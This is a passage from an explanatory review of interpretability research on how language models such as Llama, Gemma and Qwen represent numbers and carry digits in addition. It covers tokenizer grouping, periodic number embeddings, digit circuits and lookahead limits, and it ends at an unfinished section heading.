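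We should expect the first three kinds of neuron in this sample, because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons that follow the digits of one column. The plots they used also average over the other columns, so a neuron that starts to respond at 880 or 920 instead of exactly 900 could still look like a detector for a hundreds digit of 9. Nikankin and colleagues note a similar limitation in their method, which would record a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 as one for 100 to 200. Plotting the activation for each result from 880 to 920 would show whether it jumps at 900, as it would with a digit code, or rises gradually.

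The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with adding each column separately. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 responds to 158 but not to 258 or 118, so its response depends on both the hundreds digit and the tens digit. Some of the remainders on Nikankin and colleagues' list, such as those after division by 7, depend on every digit. If many of the neurons with a large effect on the answer combine digits like this, the model does not add each column separately, even though patches can change one digit at a time.

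## How do tokens shape the digit structure, and where does base 10 come from?

The neuron studies mostly used numbers below 1000, which Llama 3 8B reads and writes as single tokens. Longer numbers take several tokens, and tokenizers split them in different places. The split affects which digits the model receives together and how many digits of an answer it must compute at once. In models trained only on addition, the split also determines whether a probe can read the last digit.

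### Cutting 1234567

Early tokenizers split numbers irregularly. GPT-3's tokenizer was built with byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Singh and Strouse point out that 710 may therefore have its own token while 711 does not. Newer tokenizers split all numbers of the same length in the same way.

| Scheme | Used by | Tokens for 1234567 | What the first token counts |
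|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Millions |
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 | 123, 456, 7 | Ten thousands |
| Groups of three from the right | Models given 1,234,567 with commas | 1, 234, 567 | Millions |

When a tokenizer groups digits from the left or makes each digit its own token, the model can't determine a token's place value until it has read the rest of the number. The token 123 represents 123 if nothing follows, 1,230 if one digit follows and 12,300 if two do, so its 3 can be a units digit, a tens digit or a hundreds digit.

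Grouping from the right fixes each digit's place within its token. The last digit of a token always counts units, thousands, millions or some higher power of 1000, so the model can use the same code for the digits of 234 as for those of 567. The first token still doesn't indicate how large the number is, because a 1 could begin either 1,234 or 1,234,567.

Left-to-right grouping suits the digits after a decimal point, though not the whole number before it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues show in *FoNE* that GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 split 12345.6789 into 123, 45, a point, 678 and 9. Places after the point are counted from the left, so the 6 in 678 is in the tenths place however many digits follow.

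### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2024, Singh and Strouse measured how much the direction of grouping affected accuracy. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, written either as plain digits, which the tokenizer groups from the left, or with commas, which make it group from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

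One of their problems is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. With commas, the groups line up, and the model can add them separately:

- 8 + 3 = 11
- 302 + 529 = 831
- 080 + 456 = 536

Without commas, the operands are split into the tokens 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, but the answer is split into 118, 315, 36. The first tokens of the operands, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a carry makes it 1183, which is one digit too long for a token. The model has to write 118 and start the next token with the 3, so every later token of the answer combines digits from two tokens of each operand.

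The answer is misaligned in this way when it is longer than both operands, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on such problems fell to 8.25 percent. When the model gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that didn't fit into the first token. Most of the remaining errors, with either grouping, were off by one in the last digit of an answer token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

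Singh and Strouse also tested other explanations for why the commas helped. Spaces, dots, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well in the same positions, so the familiar look of 8,302,080 was not the cause. Separators in the left-to-right positions and added spaces in the prompt also gave the model extra tokens, but neither helped. When given a problem without separators, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as with commas if it first rewrote the numbers in groups from the right. It could convert between the groupings in writing, but apparently not while computing a single answer token.

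Frontier models have since become much better at addition. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly, even when they wrote little or no reasoning first. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that the proprietary ones complied. Accuracy this high makes an effect as large as the one in GPT-3.5 unlikely, though some misaligned problems may still be harder. Multiplication and division remained difficult without long written reasoning.

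### Three digits at once, or one

A model with three-digit tokens has to work out all of 578 before it can write any of it, because 578 is a single token. A model with single-digit tokens can write the 5 first, then work out the 7 and the 8 in later steps, with the 5 already in the text. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model therefore learn different tasks, and that the difference lies in their output rather than their input.

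They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens, using the same carry-free problems and Fisher scores as for Llama. They measured neurons at the position where the model is about to write the first digit of the answer, starting at layer 28, when the operands have reached that position. The hundreds circuit included an average of 70 to 90 percent of the neurons per layer and lasted to the final layer. The tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 but then shrank sharply. No neurons qualified for a units circuit, even at their lowest threshold, which requires a column to explain about 29 percent of a neuron's variation.

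Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit checks whether a carry will change the hundreds digit. That fits its timing, since the model needs the carry before it outputs the first digit. The circuit also appeared in problems without carries, where the tens digits don't affect the correct answer's first digit. This fits too, because the model has to check the tens digits to determine whether there is a carry. But the scores show only that the neurons respond to the tens digits. Patching in their activations from a problem with a carry, and seeing whether the answer's first digit changes from 5 to 6, would test what they do.

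Baeumel and colleagues patched the hundreds circuit, which raised the probability of the inserted digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. They call this result somewhat trivial because the patch replaces most of the neurons in each layer.

The comparison suggests that Llama 3 8B has separate circuits partly because it produces several digits at once. It outputs the hundreds, tens and units in the same step, and all three circuits are present together. In Gemma, the same neurons might handle whichever column comes next. If so, many of the neurons that follow the hundreds column should follow the units column once the model has written 57. Repeating the measurement at that point would test this.

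### Collecting the digits at the last token

Levy and Geva's probes could read a multi-token number at its last token only after the first few layers, once attention had brought in the earlier digits. Llama's tokenizer keeps 375 as one token but splits 1375 into 137 and 5. The 7 is the tens digit of both numbers, but it is the middle digit of its token in 375 and the last digit of its token in 1375. Copying the code for 137 to the final position unchanged would put the 7 on the units circle, where the 5 already is. So besides bringing the digits together, Llama has to either move each digit of 137 up one place or keep the earlier token's digits in separate directions.

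Levy and Geva's probes read most numbers correctly on both sides of 1000, but this doesn't show whether Llama moves the digits into their proper places. A probe trained on numbers from both ranges can add up two sets of directions, one for digits in their original place and one for digits from the previous token. Training the probes only on numbers below 1000 and testing them on numbers from 1000 to 1999 would separate the possibilities. If Llama moves the digits, the probes should still work. Otherwise, they should read the 7 of 1375 as a units digit or miss it.

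Much less is known about numbers above 2000, for which Fu and colleagues read the last few digits together rather than one by one. A number such as 1234567 would be a harder test for Llama than their mostly six-digit numbers, because six of its seven digits come before the last token and none of its groups starts at a thousands boundary. The model may not collect all the digits at the last token, since attention can look up 123 and 456 at their own positions when they are needed. A probe that failed at the last token therefore wouldn't show that the model had lost the digits.

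### Periodic vectors without readable digits

Fu and colleagues found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of transformers, newer networks without attention, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed vector. They also found these periods without using a model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of text.

Rounding is a likely reason for the peaks in the counts. People write 350 more often than 347, so frequency rises at every multiple of 10. GPT-3's vocabulary shows the same pattern. Singh and Strouse found that nearly every multiple of 10 was among the three-digit strings common enough to get their own token.

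A system can thus have a wave of period 10 merely because it registers how common each number is, and this wouldn't let a probe tell 3 from 7. Fu and colleagues' proof that a strong wave isn't enough uses vectors with a single entry. For the last digit, their construction is

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

so that 375 lies at 5A + 37B. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers depends only on A. Whether the last digit is readable depends on B as well.

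If A is 5 and B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and all those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a probe can separate the digits by cutting the line in nine places. If B is 60 instead, 375 lies at 2245, 376 at 2250 and 380 at 2280, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier can give each digit only one stretch of the line, and every long stretch contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers. For the numbers from 0 to 999, it can be right at most 10.9 percent of the time, even though the waves are just as strong as before.

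In real models, number vectors have many entries, so a probe can be used to find directions in which numbers with different last digits are far apart and numbers with the same last digit are close together. The Fisher score is based on the same comparison for a neuron. The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on text had a stronger signal at period 10 than their transformer. But in the LSTM's best direction, the ratio of the variation between digits to the variation within them was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer's, and the classifier did no better than chance.

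The cause seems to be the network's design. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, the score for the last digit rose from about 0, which is chance level, to 39 out of 100. The score for whether a number is odd or even rose to 85.

### What in ordinary text teaches the last digit?

Levy and Geva suggest that models learn to represent numbers in base 10 because a number's decimal digits are often useful in their training text. Fu and colleagues tested which features of the text matter. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of educational web text, varying either the text or how much of it the model could see at once. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify a number's last digit from its vector.

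| What the model trained on | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| Segments with at most 8 number tokens | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Segments with at most 2 number tokens | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Segments with at most 1 number token | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
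| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in every condition. Only the readability of the last digit changed, and it disappeared with random numbers, so these frequencies alone don't make the last digit readable.

Much of the information comes from the surrounding words. The score fell by about two thirds when number sequences were swapped in from other documents, which preserves the order of the numbers but breaks their connection with the text. It fell by about half when each segment was limited to one number token, which keeps the connection with the text but removes the order. This limit also separates the tokens of a long number, so the model can learn something about last digits without seeing how tokens such as 123 and 456 combine.

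Even windows of two tokens gave a score of 40.6. English ordinals may be part of the reason, although Fu and colleagues didn't test this. The suffix "rd" follows 3, 23 and 43, and "st" follows 21 and 31, so a model has to treat most numbers with the same last digit alike to predict the suffix. A convention for writing numbers in base 10 can therefore shape the vectors without any arithmetic.

Apart from the failure of the LSTM, the architecture and the optimizer made a smaller difference. The table compares two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training, on the original text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, which pass information along the text without standard attention.

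| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was better for all three. In the transformer, the waves and the readable last digit developed gradually and together.

The best transformer scored 96.1 for odd and even, but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, which is lower than its score for the last digit. On a units circle, 3 and 8 lie opposite each other, and a linear classifier can't group opposite points for all five remainders. It needs a wave of period 5, on which 3 and 8 coincide. If the ten digits instead formed ten groups in unrelated directions, the lower score would be unexpected, because a probe that could identify an 8 could also group it with 3. The scores suggest that this small model had a strong wave of period 2 and a weaker one of period 5. In the larger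 pretrained models, probes could read both remainders almost perfectly.

These experiments explain the units circle better than they explain a full digit code. Fu and colleagues tested these models only for remainders after division by numbers up to 10, so the results don't show what leads a model to learn the tens and hundreds digits of 375.

The number vectors also matter for arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, and that giving them only the pretrained token vectors closed the gap. Fu and colleagues trained two of their text models further on addition, and the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with random numbers. But a model can't learn what text normally shows about quantities if the numbers are random, so the readable last digit may not explain the difference.

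### Models that see only addition

Training on arithmetic can also produce the periods 2, 5 and 10, provided the numbers are too long for one token. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers with one to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. With either optimizer they used, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could eventually be read almost perfectly from the number vectors.

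Their explanation is that an answer token has to wrap around at 1000. In 123456 + 234789 = 358245, the last groups add up to 456 + 789 = 1245, and the model has to write 245, the sum modulo 1000. Because 1000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, any two numbers with the same remainder modulo 1000 also have the same remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The models use the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so training them to get the remainder right directly changes those vectors.

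Fu and colleagues' formula assumes that the groups of digits line up with the thousands. If the groups are cut from the left, the last token of an answer may have only one or two digits. The model then has to compute the sum modulo 10 or 100, and the same reasoning still applies.

When every operand and every sum fits into one token, no sum wraps around. Fu and colleagues trained other transformers on all pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 999, about half a million problems. These problems would look the same if numbers started again from 0 at 1111 instead of 1000, so training on them doesn't favor base 10. The waves in these models had arbitrary periods that differed between runs, and accuracy on the last digit stayed near chance. This explains why the circular probes for the last digit worked after training on long numbers but not after training on short ones.

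One of the short-number runs learned to solve problems it hadn't seen, even though its last digits remained unreadable. A transformer can therefore add three-digit numbers without a units circle in its number vectors, though it might build one in a later layer.

Two further experiments changed either the tokenizer or the base in which the problems were written, and nothing else. For sums of six-digit numbers, three-digit tokens produced waves with the usual periods and remainders that probes could read, while a tokenizer that gave most numbers a single token produced neither. In base 15, probes could read only the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance.

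Fu and colleagues explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5, so a model can divide the problem into two easier ones. Remainders modulo 15 split the same way, into remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. Because 16 is a power of 2, it can't be split this way. This accounts for the smaller periods in bases 10 and 15, but it is less clear why the base-16 model didn't learn a single wave of period 16.

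A model trained on arithmetic thus learns whatever base the problems use, if the tokens force it to wrap around. A model trained on ordinary text has both influences, because the text contains words that depend on a number's last digit and long numbers split into several tokens.

### Building the waves in

Developers could supply the waves from the start instead of leaving models to learn them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *FoNE* after finding similar waves in pretrained models. Their method, Fourier Number Embedding, replaces all the tokens of a number with one token whose vector they calculate from the number's value.

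For 18, as Zhou and colleagues illustrate on their project page, the first two entries give the position on a wave of period 10 and the next two the position on a wave of period 100:

- period 10: 18 × 36° = 648°, or 288° after a full turn, which gives (0.31, −0.95)
- period 100: 18 × 3.6° = 64.8°, which gives (0.43, 0.90)

Longer numbers use additional pairs for periods of 1000 and so on. The method fills the rest of the vector with zeros and adds the result to the ordinary word vector. The model therefore receives the place value of every digit at once and doesn't have to assemble the number from pieces.

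To write a number, the method takes two entries of the final hidden state for each digit and chooses the digit from 0 to 9 whose position on a circle is closest. The input consists of waves, but the output uses a separate circle for each digit, so the model has to learn to correct for the difference in every digit above the units. For example, on the wave of period 100, the position of 18 is closer to that of 2 on the tens circle (72 degrees) than to that of 1 (36 degrees).

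In the version published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report that their method needed 64 times less training data than ordinary tokens to reach 99 percent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition. It used a third as many tokens per number as a standard tokenizer and a sixth as many as single-digit tokens. It was the only method they tested that made no mistakes on more than 100,000 test problems. These results show that waves are a good format for learning arithmetic, but they don't show that pretrained models use waves in the same way.

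Kreitner and colleagues point out that the format suits addition much better than multiplication. To add 27 and 15 on the wave of period 100, a model adds 97.2 and 54 degrees to get 151.2 degrees, the position of 42, with no separate step for the carry. The same method works on each wave separately. But in 27 × 15 = 405, the tens digit depends on 2 × 5, on 7 × 1 and on the 3 carried from 7 × 5, so the model has to combine information from different waves.

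Their own alternative, BitTokens, uses base 2 instead of base 10. It gives the model each number in the binary floating-point format that computers use, as a row of ones and zeros for the sign, the scale and the significant digits. Small language models trained with it learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide almost perfectly. That networks can learn arithmetic this well from base-2 input supports the view that ordinary models use base 10 because people write numbers that way, not because it has any advantage for calculation.

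## How does a carry get from one digit to the next?

If a model added 47 and 38 only by adding angles on a separate circle for each digit, it would answer 75 instead of 85. The units circle would go past a full turn and end at 5, and the tens circle would end at 7. To get 85, the model needs some way to move the tens circle one step further.

On a wave of period 100, the angles for 47 and 38 are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, which add up to 306 degrees, the angle for 85. The total includes the carry because the units digits also contribute to it. The 7 and the 8 together add 54 degrees, 36 for the carried ten and 18 for the remaining 5.

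Some difficulty remains with the wave, because the model still has to turn the angle into a tens digit. The sum 47 + 32 = 79 is at 284.4 degrees and 47 + 33 = 80 is at 288 degrees, so the model has to distinguish angles 3.6 degrees apart to choose between a 7 and an 8. A second wave that gives the units digit makes this easier, but without one, the model can tell whether there was a carry only if it reads the angle precisely enough.

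Separate digit circles also contain enough information to recover the carry. When two units digits add up to 10 or more, the units digit of their sum is smaller than either of them (7 + 8 = 15, and 5 is smaller than both 7 and 8). Otherwise, it is at least as large as both. A model could therefore detect the carry by comparing digits, but this requires an extra step beyond adding angles.

One result from Llama 3.1 8B fits the wave account. For questions such as "What is six months after August?", Feucht and colleagues tested where in the network they could swap the starting month and get the expected answer. The swap nearly always worked just before the MLP in layer 18, but its success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it. From that layer on, swapping the result worked instead. The model seems to go from 6 and 8 to 14 in one step, with no sign of a carry added later. However,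 the numbers are so small that the model could have learned many of the sums individually.

### 572 or 582?

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the group of neurons that mainly affects the last digit, also passes on the carry. They ran the model on 347 + 415 = 762, where the units column produces a carry, and inserted the activations of the units neurons into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 572 if these neurons only determine the last digit, or 582 if they also pass on the carry.

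In 200 pairs of this kind, answers like 572 gained the most probability, and answers like 582 gained much less. The tens circuit gave the same result. When the inserted activations came from 347 + 482 = 829, the model favoured 528, which omits the carry into the hundreds, over 628.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. Other neurons could compute the carry directly from the operands, and because the patch didn't change those neurons, they would still indicate no carry, since 7 + 1 is less than 10. But the researchers chose the units neurons using problems without carries, so the patch could have missed neurons that detect carries even if they belong to the same mechanism.

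The result is also weak evidence against a wave code in which the patch changes the last digit but leaves the rough size near 578. A model with this code should be more likely to answer 582 than 572, but 572 is only slightly further from 578.

In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, the tens circuit passes on a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, took the tens circuit's activations from problems like 347 + 482 = 829 and inserted them into runs on problems like 347 + 231 = 578, at the point where the model writes the first digit. The probability of a 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of a 6 rose by 48.8. The probability moved to 6, which is 5 plus the carry, rather than to the 8 of 829, so the patch transferred the carry without the rest of the hundreds column.

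The two models may differ because Gemma needs only the carry from the tens column when it writes the first digit, while Llama's tens neurons have to supply the tens digit itself in the same step. Llama's carry may take another route.

### Writing the answer from the left

The school method starts with the units, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first. For 147 + 255 = 402, it has to start with the 4, even though the hundreds add up to only 3. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the units, which they do because 7 + 5 = 12. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the operands. In longer numbers, a carry can pass through any number of columns that add up to 9.

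Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models look ahead only one digit when they add. To write a digit, the model uses the digits in that column and the sum of the next column to the right, and ignores everything further right. With two operands, a column sum of 8 or less never produces a carry and a sum of 10 or more always does. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the model can write 4 as the hundreds digit. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones, which the model ignores, and it has to guess between 3 and 4.

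The tests covered Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which write numbers one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B, which writes them in groups of up to three digits. On three-digit sums without a solved example in the prompt, Mistral got the first digit right in 94.0 percent of cases, Gemma 2 2B in 92.2 percent and Gemma 2 9B in 98.8 percent. Adding one solved example raised these figures to 96.2, 94.6 and 99.2 percent.

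They also trained probes to read the answer's digits from the hidden state when the model is about to write the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, the probes were less than 24 percent accurate for the units digit at every layer, and notably more accurate for the tens digit. In Llama, the probes could read all three digits, which the hidden state has to contain because the model writes them together.

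### How often is one column not enough?

We can calculate how often a one-digit lookahead leaves the carry undecided. Suppose that a model adds m random numbers, where m is at most 10. Each column can receive a carry from 0 to m − 1. If a column's sum ends in the digit u, the highest possible incoming carry raises it to the next multiple of ten only when

u + (m − 1) ≥ 10

When m numbers are added, an incoming carry can change the outgoing carry if the sum of the digits in that column ends in one of the m − 1 digits from 11 − m to 9. With two numbers, the sum must end in 9. With three, it can also end in 8, because an incoming carry of 2 turns 18 into 20.

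All ten last digits are equally likely. Whatever the other operands contribute, adding one more random digit gives each last digit the same chance. The share of undecided columns is therefore

(m − 1) / 10

or 10 percent for two operands and 20 percent for three. This applies to digits from the hundreds upwards. The tens digit is always decided, because the units column below it receives no carry.

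Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann expect higher accuracies because they treat all column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, more than any other sum, but they count it as one of 19 equally likely sums. The table compares the two calculations, assuming that the model chooses at random, with equal probability, whenever the carry is undecided.

| Operands | Undecided when the next column's sum ends in | Share of columns | Accuracy with random digits | Accuracy if all sums were equally likely |
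|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 8 or 9 | 20% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 30% | 85% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 5 to 9 | 50% | 75% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 90% | 55% | 55.5% |

As the number of operands grew, the measured accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models roughly followed the falling curve in the last column, but it was below the curve for eight to ten operands. By the same reasoning, looking ahead two lower digit columns would leave only (m − 1)/100 of cases undecided, and each further column would divide that share by ten.

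### Does the lookahead stop at one digit?

Gemma 2 9B scores 98.8 percent with two operands, which is higher than the shortcut could reach by either calculation. To see where the models make mistakes, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann wrote 100 problems for each of five carry patterns. The table gives the share of problems where the first digit was right.

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
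|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the errors are in the last two rows, where the next column doesn't determine whether there is a carry. A model that ignored the units column couldn't tell these two kinds of problem apart. It would write the higher digit equally often in both, so its accuracies in the two rows would add up to 100 percent, however it guessed. The actual sums are 148 percent for Mistral, 143 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 174 percent for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must get some information from the units column. The researchers suggest that Gemma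 2 9B tends to write the higher digit when unsure, which would explain its 94 percent accuracy in one row but not its 80 percent in the other.

The low accuracy of the probes for the units digit is compatible with this. The units column affects the hundreds digit only through whether it reached 10, so the model can write the hundreds digit without representing the exact units digit. A probe for whether the units column reached 10 might have been more accurate.

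Llama 3 8B got the first digit right in at least 99 percent of cases for all five patterns, so it can follow a carry through several columns within one token. The difficulty reappears when a carry crosses from one token to the next. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the model writes 223 before 016, and the 3 in 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit fell sharply in such problems. Llama 3 70B got it right 48 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the carry started in the hundreds and 79 percent when there was no carry.

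A model that wrote the units first would need to look back only one column to find the carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes the rule for a kind of model that can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. If a column's digits add up to 9, a written 0 shows that the column received a carry and passes one on, while a written 9 shows that it did not.

However, an ordinary language model may have little practice at writing numbers from right to left. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, asked three versions of OLMo 3 7B to write the digits of a sum in that order. The fully trained version's accuracy was 56.9 percent, compared with 85.9 percent in the usual order. The two figures come from different problems, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

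Dalton also found that a long chain of carries does not by itself make a sum hard. All three versions were at least 96.8 percent accurate on sums in which a carry passes through every column. Their accuracy was lowest, at 66 to 74 percent, on problems whose digits suggest a long chain that doesn't occur.

### A carry with decimal places

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a continuous estimate of what the lower columns contribute, and rounds it down to get the carry. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 addition problems, each with three 10-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token, and they stopped each answer at its first mistake, so the digits before every hidden state they examined were correct. They mostly analyzed the last layer, at the point where the model writes the fifth digit.

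UMAP plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close together. A UMAP plot of the hidden states shows ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes. Inside each cluster, the points form three strands, according to whether the column receives a carry of 0, 1 or 2.

The strands in neighbouring clusters connect to form longer threads. For example, if the digits in a column add up to 1 or 11, the model should write 1 with no incoming carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. These three groups of cases lie along one thread on the map, and most of the model's mistakes lie in the gaps between them. Wen and colleagues call such a thread an Iso-Raw-Sum Trajectory because the column sum before the carry stays the same along it.

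They define the continuous quantity, Φ, as

Φ = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + ...

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units digits to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and its whole part, 1, is the carry. The hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the hundreds digit of the answer, 651.

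The digits after the decimal point in Φ are the ones the model has not yet written, here 51. So the model can easily get a carry wrong when those digits start with a 9, which puts Φ just below a whole number, or with a 0, which puts Φ just above a whole number.

Rounding Φ also accounts for the difference between digits and waves. If we add Φ to the column sum without rounding, we get 5 + 1.51 = 6.51, or 234.36 degrees, which is exactly where 651 lies on a wave of period 1000. If we round Φ down first, we get 6, or 216 degrees, which is the position on the hundreds circle. We would expect to find a smooth estimate of Φ inside the model if it computes with waves or with a value code and rounds only when it has to choose a digit.

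### A noisy threshold

Wen and colleagues explain the errors by assuming that the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off:

- estimated Φ = Φ + noise
- carry used = whole part of the estimated Φ

The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under Φ, and the second covers estimates that reach the next one. The formula predicts many errors near whole numbers and almost none halfway between them.

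Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors follow this pattern. The best fit, with σ of about 0.05, accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. σ was about the same for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and about 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, with slightly poorer fits. It rose to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. The table shows what the formula predicts for a few values of Φ.

| Φ | Three operands (σ = 0.05) | Four operands (σ = 0.12) | Five operands (σ = 0.25) |
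|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.96 | 21% | 37% | 44% |
| 1.99 | 42% | 47% | 48% |

But a strict one-digit lookahead would also produce errors near whole numbers. The figures here are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published result. With three long random operands, a column receives a carry of 0, 1 or 2 in about 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 of cases. If the next digit of the answer is 9 or 0, the lookahead leaves the carry undecided five times out of six, so deciding by coin toss gives an error rate of 42 percent. The error rate is 8 percent if the next digit is 8 or 1, and zero for all other digits.

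The noise model puts errors in nearly the same places, but predicts fewer of them. Averaged over all values of Φ, noise with a σ of 0.05 makes about 4 percent of digits wrong, compared with 10 percent for a one-digit lookahead. At those rates, about two thirds of the 10-digit sums would be entirely right with the noise, and a little under 40 percent with the lookahead. Qwen3-4B got 28 percent right. The fitted noise therefore predicts where errors occur better than how many there are.

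The two explanations differ most when the next column adds up to 18 and receives no carry, which puts Φ between 1.8 and 1.9. One-digit lookahead can't rule out a carry of 2 in this case, so it would be wrong half the time. Under the other explanation, with a σ of 0.05, fewer than one in a thousand answers should be wrong at Φ = 1.82. Separating the errors by column sum as well as by Φ would show which explanation is more accurate.

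### How far can we trust the map?

Any flat map of a 2,560-dimensional space distorts it. UMAP is designed to preserve which points are neighbours, so the distances and apparent paths between clusters may be misleading. Principal component analysis, which can't bend the space, showed the digit clusters but not the strands. Its first two components covered only 18 percent of the variation, so the strands could still lie in other directions.

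Wen and colleagues therefore also measured distances in the full space, from the average hidden state for one digit and carry to the other hidden states with the same column sum. For each of the ten possible last digits of the column sum, the distance was greater when Φ was further from the average's own range. The only exception was between 9 and 0, which are far apart in the last layer. That layer doesn't arrange the digits on a closed circle, perhaps because the model is already preparing to write a particular token.

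Probes for discrete carry values identified the incoming carry from the same hidden states with 96.8 percent accuracy. A probe trained to estimate Φ gave the right carry after rounding down in 92.1 percent of cases. This difference would be surprising if the model had only a continuous estimate. The hidden state may contain an already rounded carry, along with some trace of how close the rounding decision was.

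In probes on earlier layers, the column sum and the answer digit abruptly became readable at layer 24 of 36, where the error in estimating Φ also dropped. The carry became easier to read first in the attention outputs and then, mostly, in the MLP outputs. This is consistent with attention bringing in information from the lower columns and the MLPs then combining it with information from the current column.

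Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry. They pushed last-layer hidden states along the line from the average for "write 4, carry 1" to the average for "write 5, carry 2". In the four cases they describe, the answer switched between 4 and 5, and states with a Φ near 2 needed a smaller push than the others. However, the two averages also differ in their output digit, so pushing a state towards the cluster for 5 should make the model write 5 even if the push doesn't change the carry. States near the boundary between the clusters should need a smaller push either way.

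Dalton looked for an earlier point in the computation where changing the carry would change the answer, and didn't find a reliable one. At the end of the prompt, probes on two versions of OLMo 3 7B predicted the incoming carry with 71 to 74 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Moving the hidden state along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than moving it in random directions. Dalton then trained a method to find which part of the hidden state to exchange between problems with different carries. Exchanging that part produced exactly the intended answer in 12.5 percent of test cases for the fully trained version and 1.6 percent for an earlier one. Copying whole hidden states for eight tokens never produced the intended answer.

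These failures show that a readable carry can be much harder to control than a readable digit. As Dalton points out, they don't show that the model lacks a carry. The interventions could have missed the right layer or position, or the model might spread the information over several layers or positions.

### Carries in small trained models

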